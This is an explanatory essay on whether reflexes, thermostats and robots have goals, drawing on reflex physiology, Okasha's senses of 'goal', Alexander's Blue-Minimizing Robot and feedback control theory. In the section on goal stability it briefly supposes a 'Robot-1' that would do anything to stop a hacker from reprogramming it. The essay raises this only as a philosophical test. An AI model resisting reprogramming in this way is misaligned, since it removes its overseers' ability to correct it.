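# Do Reflexes Have Goals? Attributing Goals to People, Animals and Simple Mechanisms

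## What a reflex is, and three things "goal" can mean

People often explain behaviour by goals. A woman runs because she wants to catch a bus, a dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out, and a person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away to avoid a burn. The last case is awkward because the movement can begin as a reflex. A reflex is a rapid response to a stimulus that a fixed nerve pathway produces without a decision by the animal. Here the pathway runs from the skin to the spinal cord and back out to the arm muscles. The person wants to avoid a burn, but is that in any sense a goal of the reflex too?

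A common view is that goals belong to whole organisms, not to their reflexes or chemistry, and that anyone who credits a reflex with a goal has confused two levels of detail at which the same system can be described. Others reply that a reflex reliably brings about a useful result, that natural selection kept it for that reason, and that it is not obvious what more a goal requires. The same question arises for thermostats and more elaborate machines.

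*The History of Reflexes Part 1* (Clarac, 2005) describes a figure in René Descartes's *De Homine* (1662) that shows an infant drawing its foot back from a fire. Descartes thought the signal passed through the pineal gland in the brain, where he believed body and soul met. Physiologists now place the basic circuit for this reflex in the spinal cord.

### From the tap to the kick

The knee jerk is one of the simplest human reflexes. Khatun, Kristinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) describe its route in *Assessing neuromuscular system via patellar tendon reflex analysis using EMG*. A doctor taps the tendon just below the kneecap, which stretches the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Muscle spindles, small sensors among the muscle's fibres, fire when the muscle lengthens. Their impulses travel along sensory nerve fibres into the spinal cord, where some branches end directly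 on the quadriceps' motor neurons. This route has only one synapse, or junction between two nerve cells. The motor neurons fire, the quadriceps contracts, and the lower leg swings forward. Other branches of the sensory fibres excite interneurons (cells that connect nerve cells within the cord), which inhibit the motor neurons of the hamstring, a muscle that would otherwise work against the kick. Once the quadriceps has shortened, the spindles shorten too and fire less.

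At the single synapse, the sensory ending releases glutamate, the most common excitatory transmitter in the vertebrate nervous system. The glutamate crosses the synapse and makes the motor neuron more likely to fire.

All this takes very little time. Khatun and colleagues blindfolded 40 healthy people so that they couldn't brace for the hammer, then struck their tendons and recorded the electrical activity of the thigh muscle. Activity began on average 17.7 milliseconds after the strike in the younger group and 20.9 milliseconds in the older one. The leg starts to move later. *Biceps femoris late latency responses and the “notching sign” in spasticity* (Gürbüz, Bilgin and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 25 healthy controls the muscle responded after 17.9 milliseconds and the joint began to move after 51.5. These times vary with the muscle and the method. *The peripheral origin of tap-induced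 muscle contraction revealed by multi-electrode surface electromyography* (2020) gives 28.2 milliseconds for the response of another part of the quadriceps.

A different reflex, the withdrawal reflex, moves a hand off a stove, and its circuit is less direct. *Automated Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex Measurements Reveal Normal Reflex Thresholds* (2020) classes it as polysynaptic, meaning that the signal crosses several synapses, with interneurons between the sensory and motor cells. The withdrawal reflex also has to move a whole limb. In *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, Eckert and Riley (2013) gave painful electric pulses to the index fingers of ten people whose arms were positioned roughly as if reaching for a stove top. Muscles at both the elbow and the shoulder responded, typically after about 80 milliseconds. Changing the angle of the joints made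 no significant difference to the timing or size of the muscle responses, and 200 trials of practising the opposite movement made very little difference.

At least in mice, this kind of movement doesn't require the brain. *Fast-conducting mechanonociceptors uniquely engage reflexive and affective pain circuitry* (2025) describes an experiment on mice whose pain fibres had been made sensitive to light. After their spinal cords were cut, the mice no longer moved when somebody brushed their hind paws, but a pulse of light on the paw still caused a fast withdrawal, then shaking.

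The stove example needs some caution because Eckert and Riley used electricity, and heat seems to be a less dependable trigger. In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* (2023), laser heat on the leg and foot evoked reflexes in 70 to 77% of people with spinal cord injuries, and in significantly fewer uninjured people. So it is uncertain how much of the jerk away from a real stove is spinal reflex and how much is a quick reaction that involves the brain. The example still works if "the reflex" means only the spinal part of the response.

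Physiologists also disagree about which responses count as reflexes. In *What do reflex and voluntary mean?*, Prochazka, Clarac, Loeb and two other physiologists (2000) tried to settle the meaning of both words and ended with five different analyses. Clarac would limit "reflex" to responses whose pathways cross one synapse or very few, which includes the knee jerk but may exclude the withdrawal reflex. Loeb would apply it to any triggered response that a person cannot voluntarily modify while it is under way, which seems to include both.

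Even the knee jerk is "fixed" only in its route, which runs from a muscle's spindles to that muscle's motor neurons. Prochazka and colleagues point out that the size of the jerk depends on what the person is doing or preparing to do, that it correlates with physical training, and that experimenters can alter it by conditioning.

### Endpoint, function and represented goal

Someone who says that the goal of the withdrawal reflex is to get the hand away from harm could mean at least three things, which call for quite different evidence. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher of science Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals, with a different sense of "goal" prominent in each. The first is a mid-twentieth-century debate about why living processes look purposive. The second is a debate among animal behaviour researchers about whether animals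 act on mental representations of what they are trying to achieve. The third is the habit among evolutionary biologists of treating an organism as an agent pursuing survival and reproduction.

In the mid-century debate, a goal was roughly an endpoint, the state a behaviour or process tends towards, whether or not anything represents that state. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach an area with more oxygen, and that the goal of a salmon's homing is to reach the stream where it hatched. He required that an evolved program guide the process, but he did not require the bacterium to represent oxygen.

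A function is what natural selection favoured a part for doing, or what a designer built a device to do. Many things have functions but are not the kind of thing that could have a goal. Okasha observes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, since antlers are not an activity or a process. When a behaviour has both an endpoint and a function, the two may differ. The philosopher Larry Wright used the example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the course of the day. The movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, as an experimenter can show with lamps, but Wright said its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely escape from predators. Even so, the endpoint and the function differ, because plankton that follow a lamp in a tank still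 tend towards a certain level of light, though they may gain no safety by it.

Evolutionary biologists often deliberately describe a behaviour's function as the animal's goal. For example, they say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because the bees "want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha defends this way of speaking as useful but denies that it is literal, because the bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. He takes "goal" here to refer to the behaviour's evolutionary function, not to whatever causes it in the individual bee.

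The debate about animal minds concerns a more demanding kind of goal, a represented goal, which is an outcome that a system represents and values, and that guides what it does. A person who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water has one. Researchers in this debate contrast a rat that finds its way out of a maze with an insect that flies towards a light, which they don't consider goal-directed. Mayr would have counted the insect's flight as goal-directed, but he and these researchers need not disagree about insects, because they use the term in different senses.

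The endpoint of the knee jerk is hard to identify. In the healthy people whom Gürbüz and colleagues measured, the knee extended by about 18 degrees, and the leg then swung back and forth about five times before coming to rest. If the endpoint is simply the final state, it is a leg hanging where it hung before. But gravity produces that state, just as it brings a marble to rest at the bottom of a bowl, and the marble is the standard example of a process that reaches a stable end without having a goal. A better candidate is the return of the stretched muscle towards its earlier length. Yet the observed movement alone doesn't show why we should choose that description over "the knee straightens" or "the spindles stop firing". Okasha regards this as a general weakness of attempts to infer goals from behaviour, since a process's actual course leaves open which of its effects is *the* goal.

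In the mid-century debate, the philosopher Ernest Nagel used the knee jerk to argue against Mayr that being controlled by an evolved program is not enough to make a process goal-directed. Such a program controls the knee reflex, he argued, yet the reflex intuitively has no goal. His objection depends on that intuition. Okasha is wary of such intuitions and suggests that the processes people class as goal-directed may have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in human observers, who have a strong tendency to see purpose where there is none.

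Function looks easier to identify. The stretch reflex is usually thought to resist unexpected lengthening of a muscle and so help keep the body steady. If that is right, the function belongs to the pathway and its ordinary work rather than to the kick in the doctor's surgery, since kicking when tapped with a rubber hammer gave nobody's ancestors an advantage. Checking the nerves and spinal cord is the doctor's purpose in producing the kick, not a purpose of the reflex.

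A represented goal would require something in the circuit that stands for an outcome. The firing of the spindles varies with the length of the muscle, so it arguably carries information about that length. But this does not amount to representing what the length should be, let alone valuing it. The lack of conscious thoughts in a spinal circuit does not by itself rule out a represented goal. Cognitive scientists routinely speak of representations in an organism's subsystems that the organism may be unaware of, and Okasha allows that these could in principle include representations of goal states. Whether a single-synapse circuit contains one depends partly on what the circuit does and partly on what representation requires.

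Some disagreements about reflexes are therefore only about the word "goal". Suppose two physiologists accept the same diagram of the knee jerk. One says that the reflex has a goal, meaning that the muscle tends to regain its length. The other says that it has none, meaning that nothing in the circuit represents an outcome. Both could be right, and they could drop the word without losing anything. But if both meant represented goals, and only one thought that some state of the spinal cord stands for the length the muscle ought to have, agreeing on usage would not settle their dispute. Nor would it settle a dispute about whether selection favoured the circuit for steadying posture or for something else, which is a question about evolutionary history.

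### One event at three levels

To assess the charge that talk of a reflex's goals confuses levels of description, we need to look more closely at what a level is. Assuming the spinal reflex does fire when the hand leaves the stove, a chemist could say that heat opens channels in the membranes of nerve endings in the skin, charged atoms flow in, a voltage change spreads along the fibre, and transmitter molecules cross a series of gaps until calcium released inside the muscle cells lets protein filaments slide past one another. A physiologist would say that pain fibres excited interneurons in the cord, which excited the motor neurons of several arm muscles. A friend in the kitchen would say that she touched the stove, it hurt, and she snatched her hand away.

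All of these can be true together. Loeb, in his part of the paper by Prochazka and colleagues, compares the situation to a cylinder of gas. An engineer who designs steam engines relies on the gas laws while knowing that the gas consists of molecules and that the laws only approximate their behaviour. Similarly, he argues, we will still need psychologists and lawyers even when we have an account of the neurons that underlie behaviour.

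The analogy is helpful, but it does not show that a reflex has no goals. Asking for the pressure of a single molecule does confuse levels, because only the gas has a pressure. But some properties occur at more than one level. A gas has mass, for example, and so does each molecule in it. Anyone who says that only the whole organism has goals must therefore show that having a goal is more like having a pressure than like having a mass.

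Timing also complicates the friend's description. In *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024) gave painful electric pulses to the sole of the foot and found that a muscle in the shin responded after 91 milliseconds on average. When they asked people to press a button as soon as they felt pain, the press took about 259 milliseconds, based on six people. The comparison is not quite fair, because the button task used a weaker current than the reflex required. Still, the wide gap suggests that the muscles are already working before a deliberate response could begin. "She snatched her hand away because it hurt" may describe a reflex and an action that closely follows it as if they were one event.

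Okasha says that traits have functions, while goals and preferences belong to the whole organism. A meerkat's alarm behaviour has a function, but the meerkat itself wants to warn its companions. He adds that we can attribute a goal to an organism only if its traits mostly work towards the same end, a condition he calls unity of purpose. An ant that carries a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. The climb serves the fluke, and a biologist who took it as a means to the ant's own ends would misunderstand it. But Okasha is explaining when an evolutionary figure of speech is apt, and he says that biologists usually apply it metaphorically. His account supports the claim that goals in that sense belong to whole organisms, but leaves open whether a part of an organism could represent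 an outcome and be guided by it.

We can compare the rival tests for having a goal on five cases. The first two are the knee jerk and a frog without a brain, which will still wipe an irritant off its skin with its leg. The third is a rat with an intact brain that has learned what a lever does and presses it for food. The fourth is a thermostat, which has no nerves and keeps a room near a set temperature by switching a heater on and off. The fifth is an imaginary robot that shoots at whatever looks blue.

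## The argument that a simple mechanism has behaviour but no goal

The blue-shooting robot comes from Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Alexander, who wrote there under the pen name Yvain, used the robot to argue that a machine can behave as if it had a goal without having one. The essay opens a sixteen-post series of the same name, in which he applies the argument to people.

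### The program, the hologram and the lens

The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program makes it roll forward a set distance, sweep the camera around, and compute the average red, green and blue values of the image. The program's only other instruction is that if the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at whatever part of the scene looks blue, and moves on.

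Anyone who watched this robot for a while would say that it destroys blue things, and might guess why. Perhaps it is a surgical robot that kills cancer cells stained with blue dye, or perhaps the US Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, "blue-minimizer" seems a fair name, since the robot apparently exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

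Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. A machine that was trying to reduce blue should destroy the projector. The robot ignores the projector, because grey doesn't reach the threshold, and fires uselessly through the hologram every time it enters the room. Next he fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow objects register as blue. The robot doesn't try to stop him or compensate afterwards. It shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone.

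To address the possibility that the robot is merely stupid, Alexander adds a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the robot's program, so it learns about itself only by watching what the robot does, and it reaches the same conclusion as the human observers. When somebody explains hologram projectors to the module, the robot's behaviour stays the same, because the program still fires at whatever registers as blue. With the lens in place, the module understands that the robot is shooting yellow objects. It may even feel ashamed and wonder why it can no longer bring itself to attack blue ones.

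Alexander has this troubled robot consult several thinkers. One tells it that robots only pretend to care about blue to impress potential allies. Another says it contains two agents, one opposed to blue and one to yellow, which might agree to alternate days. Alexander thinks these explanations are partly true, but that the basic mistake was to call the robot a blue-minimizer in the first place.

He thinks a more careful description of the goal would not help. We could say that the robot minimizes whatever its present visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. He compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms to a formula until it passes through every measured point. Such a formula usually predicts the next point badly. He calls the robot a behaviour-executor, a system that carries out fixed responses without aiming at a result, and contrasts it with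 a utility-maximizer, which chooses actions by how good it expects their outcomes to be.

Readers who replied to the essay ran into the same difficulty. One suggested that the robot at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another objected that if somebody put a blue-tinted mirror in front of it, the robot would shoot itself, which would leave it barely able to shoot. A defender of the suggestion answered that a destroyed robot never sees blue without shooting, but then thought of a robot with an indestructible camera and an ordinary gun. That robot would fire at the mirror, lose its gun, and go on seeing blue without shooting. The defender then changed the goal to *trying* to shoot, but noticed that the robot would just as readily fire a shot that damaged its own program and stopped it from trying. The defender was then inclined to agree with Alexander.

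The same program can also have the opposite effect. One commenter imagined a blue goo that absorbs laser energy and grows, and another imagined blue aliens who thrive on lasers and would see the robot as an automatic baby feeder. If a goal is only an endpoint, the robot's goal is less blue in one world and more blue in another, although nothing inside the robot has changed.

### The designer's goal and the robot's

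Alexander argues that calling the robot a blue-minimizer is "a confusion of levels". He writes that minimizing blue was the Department of Homeland Security's goal, and that this purpose was lost once it was turned into code.

The word "levels" is a little misleading here. A chemist, a physiologist and a friend in the kitchen can describe the withdrawal of a hand at three levels because each describes the same event in a different amount of detail. But the Department is a separate organisation that existed before the robot and had it built. A less detailed description of the robot's circuits would describe the whole robot, not the Department. The mistake Alexander describes is therefore a designer-mechanism confusion, which credits a device with a goal that belongs to whoever, or whatever process, made it. It is not a whole-part confusion, which credits a part with a goal that belongs to the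 whole, or the reverse.

In animals, it is easy to confuse the designer's goal with the goal of the whole animal. When a hand touches a hot stove, pulling it away serves both. Natural selection, in the designer's role, favoured a circuit that gets hands away from harm, and the person wants to avoid a burn. It is therefore easy to miss that "the goal isn't really the reflex's own" could mean either that the goal comes from selection or that it belongs to the person. The two differ if the person is carrying a hot dish and badly wants not to drop it. A withdrawal reflex would then work against what the person most wants at that moment, while still doing what selection favoured it for.

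The two confusions also need different arguments. A designer's having a goal doesn't show that the device lacks one. If the Department recruited a soldier instead of building a robot, the soldier might come to want exactly what the Department wants. Richard, a commenter who worked on control theory, argued similarly that the designers have one goal and the robot another, and that the first doesn't rule out the second. So Alexander can't rely on the Department's goal alone, and needs the hologram and the lens to show that the robot did not acquire that goal.

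Another commenter thought we can say that both the designer and the robot have a goal, provided we notice that the words mean partly different things. Both work towards the same end, but only the designer intends it. Better target-recognition software would make the robot more effective without giving it intentions. This seems a sensible way to talk about the robot, but it helps less with reflexes, because natural selection doesn't intend anything either. In a later post, Alexander lists evolution among the things that merely behave. We can deny that the robot has a goal and still attribute one to the Department, but nobody intended the knee jerk, so denying it a goal leaves only a function.

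### Staying a goal when circumstances change

Alexander's clearest test for a real goal is whether it stays a goal whatever the context. He gave this test in reply to Richard, who identified goals with quantities that feedback holds steady and held that the robot does have one. Alexander asked him to imagine Robot-1, a machine that really has the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram Robot-1 to make cars, it would do anything it could to stop him, because his success would leave more terrorists alive.

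The blue-shooting robot shows no such stability. It doesn't stop people from putting a lens on its camera, and it wouldn't take the lens off even if it had an arm. We can't say its goal is to follow its program either, since it wouldn't fire at somebody who walked up to change the program. Alexander argues that "it wants to minimize blue" and "it runs this code" lead to different predictions. He compares them to Newton's and Einstein's mechanics, which agree except in edge cases.

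The argument combines two requirements for having a goal. The first is that a system should change its methods when circumstances change, so that it still reaches the same result. The blue-shooting robot fails this requirement in the room with the projector. The second, which is much stronger, is that the system should protect the goal itself from being altered. To do that, it needs some understanding of how it works and how it would act if it worked differently. A rat that presses a lever for food presumably has no idea what reprogramming is, but that seems a poor reason to deny that it presses the lever in order to eat.

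Several commenters preferred something like the weaker demand. One suggested that in goal-driven behaviour the means vary while the end stays *relatively* constant, and that the means are often prepared before they are needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded the forum, observed that the robot has no model of the world for predicting the results of its choices, so it doesn't steer the world towards any particular state when the context changes.

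### Cookies, astronauts and the heart

Alexander applies the stronger demand to human desires in *To what degree do we have goals?*, a later post in Yvain's series. He asks us to imagine being on a diet and feeling an urge to eat a cookie on the table. If there were no cookie on the table, only a red button that would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, Alexander says he would feel no urge to press it. He would not hesitate to press a green button that removed the urge to eat cookies, although he would then eat fewer of them. And if somebody took the cookie away and distracted him, he wouldn't be upset later about missing it.

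Alexander contrasts this with Timmy, a boy who wants to be an astronaut. Timmy would press a button that made him one. He would avoid a button that removed the desire, because then he would never become an astronaut. If a distraction made him miss the deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry. So Timmy has something like a genuine preference, whereas the dieter has only a tendency. Alexander writes that no lobe of the dieter's brain is trying to bring about a world in which cookies get eaten. He therefore thinks negotiating with one's unconscious urges is as pointless as offering tornadoes empty villages to destroy in exchange for leaving the towns alone.

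These cases may not show what he wants. The red button delivers the cookie to the stomach and so skips the taste. If the urge is for the taste, we should expect people to be indifferent to the button, and many dieters might be tempted by one that put the cookie on the tongue. The green button has a different problem, because people may want to be rid of a desire that interferes with a stronger one. A commenter gave the example of wanting to read an entertaining website when he should be preparing for a job interview. He would disown the desire before the interview and happily indulge it afterwards, and it is hard to believe that it became a goal only when the interview ended. Another commenter doubted that anger is evidence of a goal, since a machine devoted to making paperclips wouldn't get angry if a supernova destroyed some of its factories. The buttons seem better at separating the desires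 people endorse from those they disown than at separating goals from mere responses.

Alexander says that water flows to the lowest level because gravity pulls it over uneven ground, not because it wants to get there. The heart speeds up during exercise because it blindly executes responses that evolution built into it, not because it wants to supply the body with more blood. He calls both behaviour-executors.

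He also explains why people find it so natural to say that simple mechanisms have goals. A player of a strategy game can't work out the computer opponent's next move from its code, but can predict that it will attack an undefended city on the border, because that would help it win. Few doctors remember every reflex that controls the heart's output, yet anyone who assumes that the heart will do whatever pumps blood effectively will rarely be badly mistaken. Alexander's readers noticed that this closely resembles Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. On this account, talk of goals is a useful shortcut that fails in unusual cases.

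Unlike the river's course, the heart's responses have a function, because selection favoured them for what they do. The heart also adjusts its work to the body's needs over a fairly wide range of conditions. Alexander's test puts the heart and the river in the same class because neither would guard its supposed goal against interference. But the test leaves out a difference that matters for reflexes, which resemble the heart far more than the river.

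In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Richard guessed that by "goal" Alexander meant a conscious, reflective and adaptive attempt to get what we really want. Alexander agreed, especially with "reflective", and contrasted a goal with a reflex, an unconscious effort to achieve something that "evolution or our designers decided to 'want' for us". The robot's module can work out that shooting the projector would be better, but this conclusion does not move the laser, so Alexander suspected that the shooting is reflexive.

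This adds the condition that the system's thinking about its goal must be able to change what it does. In the story of Robot-1, a goal only had to survive changes in circumstances. A machine might strongly resist changes to its goal without any conscious reflection, and a person might reflect at length on a goal that lasts only a week.

The knee jerk meets neither condition. The leg kicks when a doctor taps the tendon, although the kick does nothing for the patient's balance, and the circuit can't distinguish a hammer tap from a stumble. The withdrawal reflex does little better, at least in the arm, where Eckert and Riley found that neither new joint angles nor short-term practice changed it much. We might expect a mechanism that steered the hand away from harm to use the muscles differently when the arm started from a different position. Changing the arm's position is perhaps the closest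 a human experiment comes to putting a lens on the robot's camera. A reflex that did adjust its movement to the body's position would come closer to meeting the weaker condition, but it would still do nothing to prevent a surgeon from rewiring it.

### Atoms, and a robot with a crude model

Richard also attacked the form of Alexander's argument. He wrote that saying the robot has no goal because it only runs a program is exactly like saying it has no goal because it is made of atoms. Physics explained rainbows, and they still exist, but it gave us reason to stop believing in kobolds, the goblins of German folklore. Richard thought goals are like rainbows, so finding the mechanism behind a goal doesn't make the goal unreal.

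This is a good objection to one reading of the essay. Alexander twice reminds us that the first paragraph gave the robot's entire program. If that were his whole argument, it would prove far too much, because Robot-1 runs a program as well. But he cares more about what the program contains. In a later post he says that if we inspected a utility-maximizing machine, we would find that its goals *are* lines in its program. The blue-shooting robot has no such line. An observer arrives at its "goal" only by generalising from its behaviour in a limited set of cases. So Richard's objection defeats the argument that the robot is "only a program", but it doesn't affect the arguments from the hologram and the lens.

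Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, imagined a more troublesome case, a robot that behaves just like Alexander's but for a different reason. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when the robot shoots. Its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, counts blue cells as bad. This robot has a represented goal, because it shoots when it expects that doing so will leave less blue.

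If this second robot is put in the room with the hologram, it fires, the blue remains, and it fires again on the next visit because it always predicts success. Its grid represents the projector only as a grey cell. With the lens in place, the robot shoots yellow objects because nothing in its grid represents a lens. From the outside, it fails in exactly the same cases as the first robot, so Alexander's cases cannot distinguish a machine without a goal from one that has a goal but understands the world very poorly. If a man who had never heard of holograms shot at one, we wouldn't conclude that he had no goals.

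The intelligent module fails in its purpose of ruling out ignorance, because the part that fires the laser still had no information about holograms. Alexander gave that information to a module that had no influence on the laser, and one commenter complained that he had described two separate and largely unintegrated systems.

A fairer test would put the missing information where it can affect the robot's action. If we improved Wei Dai's model to represent projectors and what they do, the robot would have a reason to shoot the projector, even with the same utility function. Alexander's original robot has no predictions to correct, so we would have to write new instructions for every new situation. The two robots make the same mistakes now, but they differ in how those mistakes could be corrected. To apply this test, we have to look inside the system or teach it something, not just watch it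 in its usual surroundings.

Even then it may be unclear what the goal is. Wei Dai asked what his robot "actually wants", since the world is not a grid of coloured cells. One reply was that it wants whatever would minimize the blue cells according to its current model, which may not amount to any coherent preference about the real world. Another was that changing its own camera would serve it as well as shooting, unless its utility function required the grid to match reality. The commenter steven0461 asked why anyone should care what the robot wants, since the robot itself doesn't. People do care what they really want, he argued, because they have extra mental structure that they can consult when their old ideas stop making sense. Another commenter imagined a robot that gives thoughtful answers about deferring to a wiser version of itself, then goes back to shooting at blue things. This example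 suggests that saying the right things about one's goals is not enough unless what one says is connected to what one does.

### What people make of their own knee jerks

The commenter endoself saw no reason why the intelligent module should think, as it does, that it is on a quest against blue. If the robot's program replaced your motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives voluntary movement, you would conclude that you had lost control of your motor cortex, not that you now cared only about blue.

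Alexander predicted otherwise. He replied that when a neurosurgeon stimulates the motor cortex and the patient's arm moves, the patient often gives a reason for moving it, such as an itch. He added that some people who can't move an arm because of brain damage say they just don't feel like moving it. He cited no studies for either claim. Another commenter expected to see through any such illusion within about a day.

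In a further reply, a commenter compared the shooting to a knee jerk. He wrote that when a doctor taps his knee, he experiences the kick as outside his control, not as a choice. He thought the module would experience the shooting the same way, as a strange reflex triggered by the colour blue.

This is a fair criticism of Alexander's story. People don't automatically infer a purpose from everything their bodies do, and a patient whose leg kicks during a medical examination doesn't conclude that they have a goal of straightening it. But the criticism has less bearing on whether the reflex itself has a goal. The feeling shows that the person didn't kick for a reason, but people can't feel what, if anything, the spinal circuit represents. The feeling may not even be a reliable guide to which movements are reflexes. Someone who touches a hot stove will often say "I pulled my hand away", as if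 it were an ordinary action, perhaps because they were glad to have moved it.

### How many human goals would pass

Alexander said in the comments that the robot was a metaphor for people. He meant to argue that our thoughts and words are by-products of the processes that determine our behaviour and do not directly control it. One critic complained that this makes consciousness a powerless spectator. Another replied that thoughts are themselves among the processes that determine behaviour.

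Alexander's example was the choice of a sandwich shop. In his account, opaque processes select a shop because its food is reportedly low in calories, and only then produce the sentence "I should go there because it's low calorie", ready for when a friend asks. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't remove the goal. The processes select the shop because of the calories, so an expected result still guides the choice, even though the sentence doesn't.

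Alexander's stronger argument is about inconsistency. People run out of burning buildings, which suggests that they dislike death very much. Most of them don't sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival, which suggests that they don't mind it so much. Each choice is as good a guide as the other, so Alexander concludes that people have a set of behaviours rather than a single preference about death. A fire triggers flight, but the thought of dying in old age doesn't trigger signing up for cryonics. He says much the same about a man who doesn't believe in ghosts but feels uneasy in a haunted house.

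By this standard, many human goals would not count as goals, and Alexander largely accepts that. He writes in the Yvain series that we expect ourselves to be utility-maximizers but act as behaviour-executors. He says our conscious goals do only "a little better" than our urges, and gives the example of a person who believes that helping others is the most important thing but gives much less than half of their income to charity. He does not say that people have no goals, and he allows that the ones they consciously endorse, like Timmy's, behave to some degree like genuine preferences.

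Some readers took this as a reason to reject the standard. One wrote that if human beings don't meet a definition of "having goals", we can easily discard the definition. He worried that we would next deny that people have beliefs, and then have to give up trying to find out the truth about the robot. This argument isn't enough by itself, because a surprising result can be correct. But we need examples of goals to know what the word means, and people's plans are the best examples we have.

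The evidence of inconsistency is also weaker than it looks. A person who flees a fire and ignores cryonics may think that frozen bodies have almost no chance of revival, or may have other uses for the money. Having competing goals is different from having none, and in most situations a competing goal will sometimes win. People also don't always defend their goals against change. One commenter described a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his clan, but who might have cared mainly about mathematics in other circumstances. If education changed his mind, most of us would say that he had one goal and later another. If a goal had to survive every change of circumstances, he would never have had either.

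It seems better to ask across how wide a range of circumstances a goal persists, and whether a fixed rule could explain the behaviour just as well. Timmy could study physics, move to another country or learn to fly, and a rule listing all these responses in advance would be impractically long. But one short rule predicts everything the blue-shooting robot does, including its failures.

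## Goals as the quantities that feedback holds steady

Richard, the commenter who insisted that the blue-shooting robot has a goal, was drawing on an idea from the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a desired one.

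With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow developed this into a general account of purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, through its effects on its surroundings and their effects on it. They argued that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. They contrasted this with behaviour that signals from the goal do not modify once it has begun, as when a machine is set in advance to strike a luminous object.

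Feedback also removes the old worry that purposes require a future state to cause present behavior. Gary Cziko explains in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, that the system already contains a goal value, compares it with present conditions, and acts on the difference until little or none remains.

### How a loop resists disturbance

A simplified heating system shows how this works. Let d be the temperature that a room would have without heating, and o the number of degrees that the heater adds. The temperature at the thermostat's sensor, p, is then

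p = o + d

The thermostat compares p with the reference value r, which is the temperature on the dial. Suppose it makes the heater's output proportional to the difference:

o = G(r − p)

G is the gain, which measures how strongly the system responds to an error. Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + G) = Gr + d, and so

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

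Suppose the dial is set to 20 and G is 9. If the unheated room would be at 0 degrees, p is 180/10, or 18, and the heater is adding 18 degrees. If the weather warms up so that the unheated room would be at 10 degrees, p is 190/10, or 19. The disturbance of 10 degrees moves the temperature by only 1, because the heater now adds 9 degrees instead of 18. If we cut the loop so that the heater keeps adding 18 degrees, the same disturbance moves the temperature by 10 degrees, to 28.

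Turning the dial up by 10 degrees raises the temperature by 9. The temperature therefore changes by nine-tenths of any change in the reference value, but by only a tenth of any change in the weather. This difference gives control theorists a reason to call r the goal and d a disturbance, although the two appear side by side in the equation.

The temperature never quite reaches 20, since without some error the heater would switch off. A higher gain brings it closer, and with G at 99 the two temperatures are 19.8 and 19.9. But the algebra gives only the point where the loop settles, if it settles. When the output takes time to act, a high gain can make the system overshoot repeatedly. Most household thermostats also switch the heater fully on or off, so the real temperature cycles around the setting.

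The heater's output is much less steady than the temperature. Cziko makes the same point about cruise control, which keeps a car's speed constant by varying the fuel. It does this without detecting the hill, headwind or trailer that is slowing the car down. A driver using it can predict how long a journey will take, but not how much fuel it will need.

Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, concludes from such cases that psychologists were wrong to look for functions that turn stimuli into responses. He claims that no function relates a thermostat's input to its output. This seems too strong, because o = 9(20 − p) is such a function, but it would be hard to discover, since p hardly varies and the owner may move the dial without telling the experimenter.

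### Powers's test for a controlled variable

William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, made feedback the basis of a general psychology, which he called perceptual control theory. He held that organisms act to keep what they sense close to internal reference values. The quantity that a feedback system holds near its reference value is its controlled variable. If Powers is right, we can identify an organism's goals by finding out which variables it controls.

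*The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) describes a tracking experiment that readers of the magazine *Byte* could run with a joystick and a computer. In a typical experiment of this kind, a person uses the joystick to keep a mark on a screen near a target while the computer keeps pushing the mark away. The hand movements look erratic on their own, but they roughly cancel the computer's pushes.

The general test starts with a guess about which variable the system controls. The experimenter works out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, the experimenter looks for the action that opposed the disturbance. To check that the system senses the variable, the experimenter also blocks the sensor, which should end the control. Several guesses may fit the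 first results, so the next disturbances have to affect the guessed variables differently.

A thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, not the temperature of the room. Opening a window on a cold day doesn't distinguish the two, because the heater works harder and the room cools much less than it would if the heater didn't respond. Richard, in the discussion of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, suggested putting a candle near the sensor. The heater then does less, and the room gets colder while the sensor stays at about the same temperature. The owner's goal of a warm room is therefore not the thermostat's goal, even though keeping the sensor's temperature steady usually keeps the room warm.

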